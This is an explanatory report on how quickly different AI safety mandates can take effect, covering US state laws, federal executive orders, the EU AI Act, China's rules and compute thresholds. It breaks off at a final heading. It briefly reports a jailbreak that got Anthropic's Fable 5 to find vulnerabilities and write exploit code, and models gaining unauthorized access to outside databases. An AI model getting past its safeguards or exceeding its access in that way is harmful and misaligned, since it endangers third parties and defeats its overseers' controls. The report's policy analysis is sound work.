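# Which AI safety measures can be mandated quickly and which cannot

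## What it means to mandate an AI safety measure quickly

An AI safety mandate is a legal requirement that companies manage the risks of the AI systems they build, with a penalty or other consequence for breach. Most of the mandates discussed here apply to frontier developers, the small number of companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. These mandates mainly address catastrophic risks, such as expert help with biological or chemical weapons, large cyberattacks, and models that evade their developer's control. Since late 2023, the US federal government, the European Union and three American states have each adopted at least one such mandate. A company's voluntary promise is not a mandate, however detailed, because breaking it has no legal consequence.

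These mandates take very different amounts of time to come into force. Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a summary by the law firm Goodwin. Large developers had 94 days before they had to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk. Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. It requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, but only from 1 January 2028, 544 days after the signature. The size of the companies cannot explain the gap, because the two laws cover much the same ones. Both apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and reserve their heaviest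 duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

### Three measures of speed

"Quickly" can refer to any of three intervals. Enactment time runs from a formal proposal to a binding legal text. Lead time runs from the binding text to the date the duty starts to apply. Verification time runs from that date until an outsider can reliably check compliance, and it may have no foreseeable end.

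A measure can be fast on one of these and slow on another, as the Illinois audit duty was. According to the bill history in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), SB 315 began in January 2025 under the title "Business-Tech" and had no action between April 2025 and May 2026. Senator Mary Edly-Allen filed the first floor amendment on 11 May 2026. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* replaced everything after the bill's opening formula with the text of the AI act. The House passed it on 27 May by 110 votes to none, and the governor signed it 56 days after the first amendment. That is extremely fast for legislation on a contested technology, but the auditors don't start work until a year and a half after that.

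Lead time also varies within a single statute. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires developers to report critical safety incidents, broadly those involving death, injury or a serious loss of control, from 1 January 2027, when the law takes effect. That lead time is 179 days, a third of the audit's.

Verification can take longer than either. Anyone can check on the first day whether a company has put a safety framework on its website, but checking whether its staff follow the framework requires access to the company. Incident reporting is even harder for an outsider to check. An Illinois developer has 72 hours to report an incident, but the statute exempts the reports from freedom-of-information requests, and the state agency's first public summary is due by 1 January 2029, two years after the duty begins. That summary will cover only incidents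 reported to the agency, so if it lists none, readers won't be able to tell whether none occurred or some went unreported.

Enactment times need careful reading because the start and end dates are not always clear. SB 315 took 56 days to enact counting from when the AI text was introduced, but 528 days counting from when a senator filed the original bill, which measures only the age of the bill number. The 56-day figure probably makes Illinois look faster than it was. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) was already describing Illinois and New York proposals with annual third-party audits in June 2025, so the idea was at least eleven months old when it appeared in this bill.

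For New York, the difficulty is the date of enactment. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 19 December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it, and signed the final version on 27 March 2026 (Davis Polk, 2026). The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repealed the entire December text and replaced it with a new article. March is therefore the better date to use. Using December would make New York look about three months quicker to enact.

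Preparation explains much of a measure's lead time. California's 94 days were feasible partly because the work already existed. According to the findings in the New York act, the major developers had voluntarily made safety frameworks an industry practice. Audits have much less existing work to build on. An earlier version of SB 53 also contained an audit duty, and the successive digests in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) show that it would have begun on 1 January 2030, more than four years after the bill was eventually signed. Legislators later removed the duty.

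The Illinois act presumably allows 544 days so that a supply of qualified auditors and some agreement on how to audit can develop. Individual companies seem to need less time, since a developer that first grows large enough to fall under the audit duty after 2028 gets only 90 days to comply.

Some lead time comes from bargaining rather than the need to prepare, so a long lead time is weak evidence that a measure is technically hard. Illinois also postponed the duty to publish a safety framework until 2028, even though any company that meets California's requirements has had such a document since January 2026. Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*, a local news report, mentions that lawmakers moved the effective date from 2027 to 2028 in late amendments.

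### In force, obeyed, effective

A duty is in force once its start date passes, but companies may not obey it, and obeying it may not make a catastrophe less likely. Legislatures control the start date, which may be why it gets most of the attention.

SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, but ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law holds companies to their own commitments without giving the state a systematic way to verify that they keep them. Enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. ARI is an advocacy group that was arguing against using SB 53 as the national standard, so it had reason to stress this gap. But the bill's history supports the objection, since legislators removed the audit that would have provided a regular check.

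None of this means that developers are disobeying. They face civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, and embarrassment if they are caught breaking a published promise. For a company in the large-developer tier, $1 million is less than 0.2 percent of annual revenue, so the embarrassment probably deters them more, but only if somebody is likely to notice the breach.

The step from compliance to lower risk is the least certain. These laws list the topics a framework must cover, such as the thresholds at which a model's capabilities become dangerous and the safeguards that follow, but they leave the thresholds and safeguards to the company. A developer could therefore comply fully by writing a weak plan and following it. Where companies were already publishing frameworks, a mandate to publish changes less than its text suggests. It does bind developers that lag behind (according to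 the New York findings, not all developers provide consistent and sufficient information), and it stops a company from quietly dropping the practice when competition tightens. These benefits are worth having but modest. Newsom himself said the bill "does a little, not enough," in remarks that ARI quotes.

### The kinds of requirement

Five kinds of requirement account for most of what governments have adopted or seriously proposed.

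- **Disclosure duties** oblige a developer to publish or file information, typically a safety framework and a report with each new model.
- **Incident reporting** obliges a developer to notify an authority when something specified goes wrong, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois.
- **Mandatory evaluations** oblige a developer to test what a model can do, or how it behaves, or to let someone else test it.
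- **Compute thresholds** set the amount of training computation above which the other duties apply, so they determine who is covered and ask for nothing themselves.
- **Architectural mandates** require developers or chipmakers to build models, supporting systems or chips in a particular way, for example with a means of shutting a model down.

An auditor checks whether a developer did what the law or its own framework requires. Audits can therefore verify compliance with disclosure, incident-reporting and testing duties, and they are the main way to shorten verification time for all three.

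Disclosure requirements have spread furthest. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds signs of a consensus on implementing and publishing safety frameworks in the California, New York and Illinois measures and in bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

### The main instruments since 2023

The table gives the dates for six instruments, with enactment and lead times in brackets. The proposal date for the California law comes from the bill history in LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), and the one for New York comes from the New York State Senate. The description of SB 1047, California's stricter 2024 bill, follows an analysis by the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025).

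| Instrument | Proposed | Adopted | Applies | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | No formal proposal stage | 30 October 2023 | Reporting within 90 days; revoked 20 January 2025 | Developers of the largest models report training plans and safety-test results to the federal government |
| EU AI Act | 21 April 2021 | 13 June 2024 (1,149 days) | 2 August 2025 for general-purpose models (415 days); other parts on other dates | Product rules graded by risk, with documentation duties for general-purpose models and testing duties for the most capable |
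| California SB 1047 | 7 February 2024 | Vetoed 29 September 2024 | Never | Risk assessments and safeguards before release, third-party audits, a ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models |
| California SB 53 | 7 January 2025 | 29 September 2025 (265 days) | 1 January 2026 (94 days) | Published frameworks, incident reports, whistleblower protection |
| New York RAISE Act | 27 March 2025 | 27 March 2026 (365 days) | 1 January 2027 (280 days) | Close to SB 53, with faster incident reports and a supervising office |
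| Illinois SB 315 | 11 May 2026 (AI text) | 6 July 2026 (56 days) | 1 January 2027 for incident reports (179 days); 1 January 2028 for frameworks and audits (544 days) | Close to SB 53, with annual independent audits |

Six instruments are too few to support a statistical claim. The EU figure of 1,149 days also has the same flaw as the Illinois figure, but in the opposite direction. It overstates how long the duties for general-purpose models took, because the European Commission's 2021 proposal did not contain them and legislators added them during the negotiations. The executive order reached developers fastest and lasted the shortest time, both because of its legal route.

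California's law also shaped the other two state laws. The New York Law Journal (2025) reports that Hochul demanded changes that kept New York's law from going substantively further than California's. Illinois then adopted most of the same text, including the definition of a critical safety incident. Copying another state's statute saves drafting time, so part of the speed in the later rows probably comes from California's earlier work.

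### Acting early or waiting

While a mandate moves through these stages, the technology it addresses keeps changing. Bommasani and colleagues wrote the California report after Newsom requested it in September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047. The report centers on an "evidence dilemma," a term from an international scientific review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Governments that act on limited evidence may adopt measures that turn out to be ineffective or unnecessary, but if they wait for stronger evidence, they may leave society unprepared, and a sudden jump in capabilities could make mitigation impossible.

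The California report leans toward acting early. It argues that evidence of risk isn't limited to harm that has already happened, because nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict what it would do. It also cites the internet, where early technical decisions persisted long after their risks became apparent. If early choices last, safety is easier to build in at the start than to add later.

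A threshold or reporting definition that legislators write in haste can outlast its usefulness, just as a network protocol can. In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Ziosi et al. (2026) describe the danger of acting prematurely as "entrenching ineffective policies." Whether this danger is greater than that of acting late depends largely on how easily a legislature can revise what it has passed. The New York and Illinois acts both direct the supervising body to recommend updates in its annual report, but adopting a recommendation still requires a new bill, which takes time to enact.

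Both reports favor resolving the dilemma by starting with rules that produce evidence. SB 53 lets companies design their own risk management but requires them to disclose it. Officials are then supposed to verify the companies' claims and use what they learn to legislate further. This approach is sensible, provided the verification happens. The Carnegie report cannot settle whether it will, because its lead writer, Scott Singer, was also a lead writer of the California report, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-led the California work, is a co-author. It is best read as an account by the policy's own designers, and even they write that California will need to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

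Events since 2025 give some idea of the risks of waiting to mandate a safety measure. In February 2025, about seven weeks after a senator introduced SB 53, the developer Anthropic reported a substantial probability that its next model would need a stricter tier of safeguards, meant for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make weapons of mass destruction. By May it had applied those safeguards to a new model because it could not rule out the need for them. SB 53 was not signed until four months later. Ziosi and co-authors write that in the year after the law passed, hypothetical risks became documented ones, as models exploited previously unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorized access to outside databases.

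The delay from waiting for evidence varies by measure. SB 53 went from introduction to application in 359 days, so a legislature that waits for evidence before requiring disclosure can expect the requirement to apply about a year after the evidence arrives. Audits take longer, even with little political opposition. If a state filed an audit bill in early December 2026 and matched Illinois's pace at every stage, the duty would apply in late July 2028. The case for starting before the evidence is complete is therefore strongest for the measures with the longest lead times, which tend to be the ones legislators and developers know least about how to carry out.

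## Which legal routes are fast

How quickly a measure can be mandated depends on the legal power used as well as on what the measure requires. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department sent AI developers a compulsory survey about their largest models, 88 days after President Joe Biden ordered it to collect the information. The department then tried to make the survey a permanent regulation and published a draft 317 days after the order, but President Donald Trump revoked the order before a final version appeared. The agency, the statute and most of the questions were the same, so the procedure probably accounts for much of the difference in speed.

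Governments have five main routes, counting voluntary agreements such as the White House Accord of September 2026. Officials often use voluntary agreements when they lack the authority or time for anything else.

| Route | Who can act | What delays it | How easily it is undone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order under existing powers | A president or agency that already holds the power | Bargaining inside the government; limits in the underlying statute | Very easily: the same official or a successor can withdraw it in a day |
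| New statute | A legislature, usually with an executive's signature | Committees, amendments, vetoes | With difficulty: it takes another statute or a court ruling |
| Agency rule after public consultation | An agency with statutory authority | Drafting, comments and replies, elections | Formally by another rulemaking, but the agency can stop enforcing sooner |
| Technical standard | Standards bodies, staffed largely by industry experts | The need for consensus | The body can revise it, or legislators can stop relying on it |
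| Voluntary agreement | Officials and willing companies | Companies' reluctance | Very easily: any company can leave |

No route has a fixed speed. Statutes alone have taken from 56 days (Illinois, counting from the first AI text) to 1,149 days (the EU AI Act). The route mostly determines how many people have to agree, and an order under existing powers can require only one person's agreement.

### The reporting duty of October 2023

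Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, giving the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from developers of the most capable general-purpose models. Developers had to describe their training plans, how they protected their models from theft, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for dangerous behavior. Biden used the Defense Production Act as the legal basis for this requirement. The 1950 law lets the president prepare American industry to support national defense, and it allows the government to demand information from companies "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise."

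The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which also runs export controls, issued a mandatory survey two days before the 28 January 2024 deadline, according to its proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024). BIS already surveyed defense-related industries regularly and had an approved procedure for doing so, which must have helped. But the survey went only to companies BIS had identified, and imposing a standing duty on every company above a threshold required a regulation.

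BIS released its proposal on 9 September 2024 (Mayer Brown, *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting*, 2024) and took comments until 11 October. Companies would have had to notify BIS every quarter of large training runs or computing clusters planned for the next six months, then answer its questions within 30 days. The requirement was light, since BIS estimated that at most 15 companies crossed the thresholds and that the new reporting would take a total of 5,000 hours a year.

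BIS appears never to have finalized the rule. Trump revoked the underlying order on 20 January 2025, 131 days after the proposal was published in the Federal Register. The revocation did not change the Defense Production Act, so the government kept the legal power to ask for the same information, but it no longer had a president who wanted to use that power.

The difficulty of the requirement probably doesn't explain the delay, since companies had already been answering similar survey questions for months. The comparison is imperfect, because the rule would also have covered owners of large computing clusters who were not developing models, and BIS may have felt less urgency once it had the survey answers.

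### The export-control order of June 2026

Trump's own order on frontier models began as a voluntary arrangement. In April 2026 the developer Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities, and the White House started drafting a response. In late May it abruptly postponed a version nearly identical to the final order (Lennett 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). According to the lobbying firm BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), the May draft gave the government up to 90 days with a model before its developer could share it with other partners. Some industry officials wanted 14 days, and the final order allowed 30.

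Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to design a framework under which developers could offer their models for review. The director of the National Security Agency would use classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models were capable enough to be covered. The order was expressly not intended to authorize mandatory licensing. The legal publication Just Security pointed out that it could not have imposed licensing anyway, because it invoked no statute that would allow it.

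Commerce found such a statute ten days later. On 9 June Anthropic had released a new model in two versions. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of partners working on cyber defense. On 12 June the company received a letter ordering it to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so within hours it shut off both models for everyone.

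The government has not published the letter or its legal basis. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thinks Commerce most likely relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Under the regulations that implement it, BIS can send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a license requirement immediately and without public consultation. Commerce had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls this letter unprecedented in breadth because it covered all foreign nationals anywhere. Rozenshtein writes that the government had never before enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

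Export control law may not cover remote access to a model. Users of Fable sent requests to Anthropic's servers and received answers, but the model itself never moved. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) explains that only access to a capability crossed the border, whereas export law was developed for transfers of goods, software and technical information. Commerce could argue that releasing controlled technology to a foreign person counts as an export even inside the United States. But in January 2026 the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many members doubted existing law covered it. Anthropic complied and Commerce withdrew the controls after 18 days, so the dispute ended without settling the question, which shows that an order can take effect and achieve its purpose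 long before anyone establishes whether it was lawful.

The facts were also in dispute. Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards, and used it to get the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code exploiting one. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. Anthropic considered the jailbreak minor and reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that all eight other models it tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same exploit. The company had an obvious interest in that result, but if it is right, withdrawing Fable removed little that an attacker could not get elsewhere.

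On 26 June Commerce let a list of trusted organizations use Mythos again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Anthropic restored Fable to the public on 1 July. By then it had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases but also caused more refusals of harmless requests. It had also agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on procedures for current and future models, and report malicious activity. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the restrictions if the company broke its commitments or circumstances changed, according to a letter described by Sobhan (2026) in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*.

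A government request can work as fast as an order when the company knows an order could follow the same day. The action against Anthropic changed what the voluntary framework meant for other developers. On 26 June OpenAI limited its new model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners because the government had asked it to. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had planned an open launch. The administration approved a broad release on 8 July. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the action against Anthropic served as an implicit threat to other developers. That is an inference about OpenAI's motives, and the center often criticizes Trump. But the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), from a think tank much friendlier to the technology industry, also describes a de facto licensing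 regime.

The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August, roughly on schedule, but had still not published it in October. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) notes that outsiders did not know which models the framework covered, who had access to it, or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

### Whether an order without a standard is a safety mandate

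The order of 12 June qualifies as a mandate because Commerce can pursue civil and criminal violations of export-control law, and Anthropic treated the order as binding. The order's stated purpose was to reduce a security risk.

The June order was closer to an emergency product recall than to a safety rule, because it gave other developers nothing to follow. A safety requirement works mainly by telling companies, before something goes wrong, what they must do to avoid a penalty. Nobody outside the government knew how serious a jailbreak had to be before Commerce would act. Anthropic argued that no developer can currently make a model immune to jailbreaks, so a rule against narrow ones would stop nearly every new release. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* objects that the same technique worked on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which faced no similar controls.

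A recall lets a government act on a serious danger without first spending a year writing a standard, and the possibility of a sudden shutdown may make developers more careful before they release a model. But a developer who doesn't know the standard can only try to satisfy the officials in charge, and may do so by improving its safeguards or its relations with the White House.

The terms of 30 June look more like an ordinary mandate, because they set continuing duties and a consequence for breaking them. However, they apply to one company, and they became known because Reuters saw Lutnick's letter. Compliance with them is also much harder to verify, since no outsider can tell whether Anthropic reports all the malicious activity it finds, whereas anyone with an account could confirm within minutes that Fable had stopped working.

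### Europe's wait for standards

The European Union had the opposite problem with its rules for "high-risk" AI. Companies knew they would have to meet a standard, but nobody had finished writing it. These rules are separate from the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models. They cover AI in sensitive uses such as hiring, credit scoring and policing, and AI safety components in products such as medical devices.

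The act describes in general terms what these systems need, including risk management, suitable training data, human oversight and accuracy. Technical standards are supposed to turn those terms into specifications that an engineer can test. If a company follows an officially recognized standard, authorities must presume that it complies with the matching part of the law. Without standards, each company has to work out for itself how much accuracy or oversight is enough, and a regulator may later disagree.

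In May 2023 the European Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to produce the documents by the end of April 2025. They missed the deadline. Their committees need broad agreement among national delegations, and for the first year they worked from an unfinished law. The high-risk rules were due to apply to sensitive uses on 2 August 2026 and to products a year later, so the delay left companies little or no time to prepare.

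In November 2025, the Commission responded with the Digital Omnibus, a package of proposed amendments that tied the start of the rules to the standards. Once the Commission confirmed that standards and other guidance were available, companies would have had six more months for sensitive uses and twelve for products. Even without the standards, the rules would have started on 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses and 2 August 2028 for products. The Commission wanted to avoid making companies comply before they could know what compliance involved, while allowing an earlier start if the committees finished sooner.

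The European Parliament and the member states dropped the trigger and made those two backstop dates the start dates because they wanted legal certainty. A company can't easily budget for a duty that begins six months after an unscheduled decision. A floating date would also have let slow committees postpone the law, including some whose members work for the companies it regulates.

Fixed dates can arrive before the standards are ready. Legislators would then have to apply the rules without the standards or postpone again. The Omnibus has already extended the lead time for sensitive uses from 780 days to 1,267, and that delay will make it harder to convince companies that there won't be another.

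The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began on time, on 2 August 2025. Instead of formal standards, companies had a code of practice to guide them, which independent experts had completed the previous month. The Act's delayed duties depended on consensus among standards committees, though the two sets of duties also differ in many other ways.

### China's rules on generative AI

China's rules for generative AI show that public consultation can be quick. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, published a draft on 11 April 2023 and accepted comments until 10 May. It and six other agencies issued the final Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services on 10 July, and the measures took effect on 15 August. The enactment time was 90 days and the lead time was 36 days.

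Consultation also changed the rules. The draft would have required providers to ensure that their systems' output was true and accurate, which no developer could have done. The final version calls for effective measures to improve accuracy and exempts systems that companies do not offer to the public in China.

The Chinese comment period was about as long as the 30 days BIS allowed in 2024, so public comment explains little of the gap between the two countries. BIS spent far longer drafting its proposal. An American agency must also respond to significant objections and expect companies to challenge the final rule in court, and it may have to finish before an election changes its leadership. The Chinese regulator could build on existing cybersecurity and data laws and had much less to fear from courts or voters.

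China's measures also differ in subject matter, dealing largely with political content, personal data and consumer protection, and little with catastrophic risk. Services that could influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms. The James Madison Institute, an American advocacy group opposed to government vetting of models, argues that registration has become licensing and now gives the Chinese government a veto over AI products. If so, an administrative duty that was quick to impose became much stronger without a new statute. This is convenient for regulators, but also a reason to be wary of giving them such broad powers.

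### Speed against durability

When an official can adopt a measure alone, a successor can usually revoke it the same way. Biden's executive order on AI lasted 448 days before Trump revoked it. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* argues that only Congress can provide a durable solution, one that binds the next administration as well as the current one.

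A formal regulation is easier to abandon than its procedure suggests. In January 2025, shortly before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which required licenses to export advanced chips and the weights of the most capable models (the numbers that make up a trained model). Companies had until 15 May to comply with most of it. On 13 May, the Commerce Department announced in a press release that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it. A year later, *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (GAO, 2026), a decision by Congress's audit office, found that Commerce had not taken the steps needed for a formal repeal, so the rule was still legally in effect, though in practice nobody had to follow it. The 2024 reporting rule might well have been abandoned the same way had it been finished.

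Statutes can also be weakly enforced, but repealing one takes a public vote, and legislators who dislike a law often find it easier to amend than to repeal. The Digital Omnibus delayed the high-risk rules by a year or more but left most of their substance in place. China's interim measures were still in force when Trump revoked Biden's order, which suggests that rules made quickly are less durable mainly where power changes hands.

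The fastest American actions also depended on the slower process of passing laws. Commerce could restrict Fable in an afternoon because Congress had passed the Export Control Reform Act eight years earlier, and Biden could demand reports within 90 days because of a statute from 1950. Congress wrote neither law for AI models, so Biden's order had to collect safety information through a survey of defense-related industry, and export controls were an awkward fit for remote access to a model.

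Congress could instead create a power for this purpose, and several bills now before it would do so. Rozenshtein wants meaningful standards and a defined process for restricting models. The Center for American Progress would allow temporary restrictions subject to mandatory disclosure, judicial review and a possible congressional override. Anthropic supports giving the government power to block unsafe releases through a transparent statutory process, and did so before the June order. Such a law would take time to pass, but later interventions under it could be fast. For example, a statute could have let Commerce act on the evening of 12 June and required it to publish its reasons the following week.

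## Compute thresholds and who is covered

Whichever legal route a government takes, it has to decide which companies the duties apply to. Most frontier AI laws use a compute threshold. The EU AI Act sets it at 10²⁵ training operations for its most demanding duties, and the three state laws set it at 10²⁶. A law with weak duties offers little protection even if its threshold is well chosen.

A threshold is also different from a cap, above which training is illegal. A developer above a threshold may train a model of any size if it meets its duties. None of the laws in force in Europe or the three states contains a cap, but some proposals for international treaties do. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight such proposals, four of which give numbers. Two would require licensing or monitoring above 10²⁵ operations and ban training above 10²⁷. The strictest would ban training above 10²⁴, a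 tenth of the EU's threshold.

### Estimating training compute

A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text. Its parameters are the numbers that training adjusts to improve those predictions. For a dense model, which uses all its parameters on every token, the usual estimate is:

training operations = 6 × parameters × training tokens

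For each training token, making a prediction takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Training a hypothetical model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations. The table compares this model with two other hypothetical ones.

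| Invented model | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Training operations | EU line (10²⁵) | State line (10²⁶) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, 400 billion parameters | 400 billion | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | Above | Below |
| Dense, 1 trillion parameters | 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | Above | Above |
| Mixture of experts, 1 trillion parameters | 50 billion | 20 trillion | 6 × 10²⁴ | Below | Below |

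A mixture-of-experts model uses only a small share of its parameters on each token. The one in the table has as many parameters as the trillion-parameter dense model and is trained on as much text, but its training takes a twentieth of the computation, so it falls below both thresholds.

The formula covers only this first stage of training. Developers then refine the model in post-training, which includes reinforcement learning, where the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, cite industry observers who put post-training at 10 to 20 percent of a model's training compute and expect the share to grow. Post-training compute can determine whether a law applies. A developer that used 8.5 × 10²⁵ operations in the first stage would be below the state threshold, but if post-training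 made up 20 percent of the total, the total would be about 1.06 × 10²⁶, which is above the threshold.

### Why thresholds are quick to write

Legislators can write a compute threshold in one sentence, and developers can apply it before training starts, because they choose the model's size and the amount of data in advance and so know roughly how much computation the run will take. The AI Act requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold. Under California's statute, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a company becomes a frontier developer once it has started training a model and intends to use enough computation. The version from the Illinois General Assembly omits the words about intent, so a company on its first large run may be less sure when its duties begin.

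Legislators could also copy an existing threshold. Biden's October 2023 order used 10²⁶, as did California's vetoed SB 1047 and then the three state laws. Ball and Ramakrishnan know of no research showing that models above 10²⁶ are especially dangerous, and describe the number as a rough way of capturing the generation of models after GPT-4. The threshold does pick out developers with a great deal of money, which is useful if the aim is to exempt small companies.

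### Why they are hard to verify

Developers report their own compute figures. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom have no independent technical way to check whether a reported figure is accurate or whether a developer has disclosed every relevant run.

An inspector could estimate the compute used in a training run from the hardware. Suppose a developer ran 20,000 chips for 100 days, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations per second. The run took about 6.9 × 10²⁵ operations if the chips were busy 40 percent of the time, which is below the state threshold, and about 1.04 × 10²⁶ if they were busy 60 percent of the time, which is just above it. The inspector would need the developer's logs to know which figure was right.

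Outside evidence is even less complete. Cloud companies' billing records show how many chip-hours a customer bought, but not what the customer did with another provider or in its own data centers. Ansari reports that software has recognized AI training from power use, network traffic and similar signals with 95 percent accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it against developers who disguise their work. Chips that counted their own operations would provide better evidence, but they still need years of research.

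Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand access to models, which should help. Its evaluation unit has 36 people (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), and they also need a reason to investigate. A training run that never leads to a public release may not give them one, even though the EU AI Act may apply to it, as *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) explains.

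Self-reporting is probably good enough for the best-known developers. A company that trains at several times the threshold and sells the result to millions of people can't plausibly claim to be below it. Relying on self-reports is a bigger problem for models near the threshold and for training runs that nobody outside the company knows about, and there is no foreseeable date by which regulators could verify those reports.

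### How thresholds age

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that the training compute of frontier language models grows fivefold a year, doubling every 5.2 months. At that rate, if legislators set a threshold at ten times the largest current training run, the frontier would reach it in about 17 months, or 3.3 doublings. Epoch AI's uncertainty range of fourfold to sixfold annual growth gives 15 to 20 months. New York's law will have taken 21 months from proposal to application, so a tenfold margin could run out before the law's duties began.

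Growth in training compute may slow. Part of it has come from training runs getting about 1.4 times longer each year, and Epoch AI expects runs to reach an economic limit of around nine months in about 2027. If that happened and nothing else changed, compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year and a tenfold margin would last about 22 months. Developers could, however, make up the difference by using more chips.

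As frontier training runs grow, a fixed threshold covers more and more models that are no longer near the frontier. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, 50 times the EU threshold and five times the state threshold. Bertuzzi wrote in April 2026 that tens of models would probably pass the EU threshold within months (*AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*). Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that such broad coverage draws regulators' limited attention away from the most concerning systems. That seems a serious problem for a unit of 36 people.

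A threshold can become too high at the same time. Better training methods reduce the computation needed for a given capability, so a model below the threshold may be able to do what once required a model above it. Raising the threshold would free regulators from overseeing older models but also exempt more of these efficient ones.

### What the laws count

OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, was trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. OpenAI also released a much smaller version, o1-mini. Ball and Ramakrishnan write that o1-mini almost certainly fell below SB 1047's threshold, although it outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics.

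Current laws do count reinforcement learning. The three state definitions add together the compute for the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. A developer therefore can't take a large existing model, improve it with little compute and report only the compute used for the improvement. The definitions do not mention failed runs or the compute used to generate synthetic training data. The AI Act's recitals expressly include synthetic data, and the European Commission (2025) added an annex on counting training compute to its guidelines. Identical models could therefore have different compute totals under EU and California law.

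Distillation, or training a small model on a larger one's outputs, is a bigger gap because the small model acquires much of the larger one's ability at a fraction of the cost. New York's original act covered models distilled from frontier models if the computation cost more than $5 million, according to a client alert on JD Supra. The final text from the New York State Senate has no such clause. The state definitions seem to count only the compute used to train the distilled model itself, even when its developer is one of the largest in the world. California encourages but does not require developers to report critical safety incidents involving models below the threshold.

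The laws also don't count inference compute, the computation a model uses when it answers a request. Giving a model more time to reason, or having it try a problem many times and choose the best answer, can substitute for a larger training run. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) suggests that a capability requiring 10²⁶ training operations in a model that answers in one pass might require only 10²⁴ in a model that uses more inference compute. These figures are illustrative, not measured, and the ratio surely varies by task. But if they are even roughly right for dangerous tasks, a model trained with far less compute than any current threshold could still have dangerous capabilities.

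Counting inference toward the threshold would be awkward because a developer plans its training run in advance, but its customers decide how much computation the model uses afterwards. A popular model could exceed the threshold by answering many easy questions. Legislators could instead count the computation a model may spend on a single task, but they would then need to account for customers who build their own software to run the model repeatedly.

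### Revenue, capability and spending

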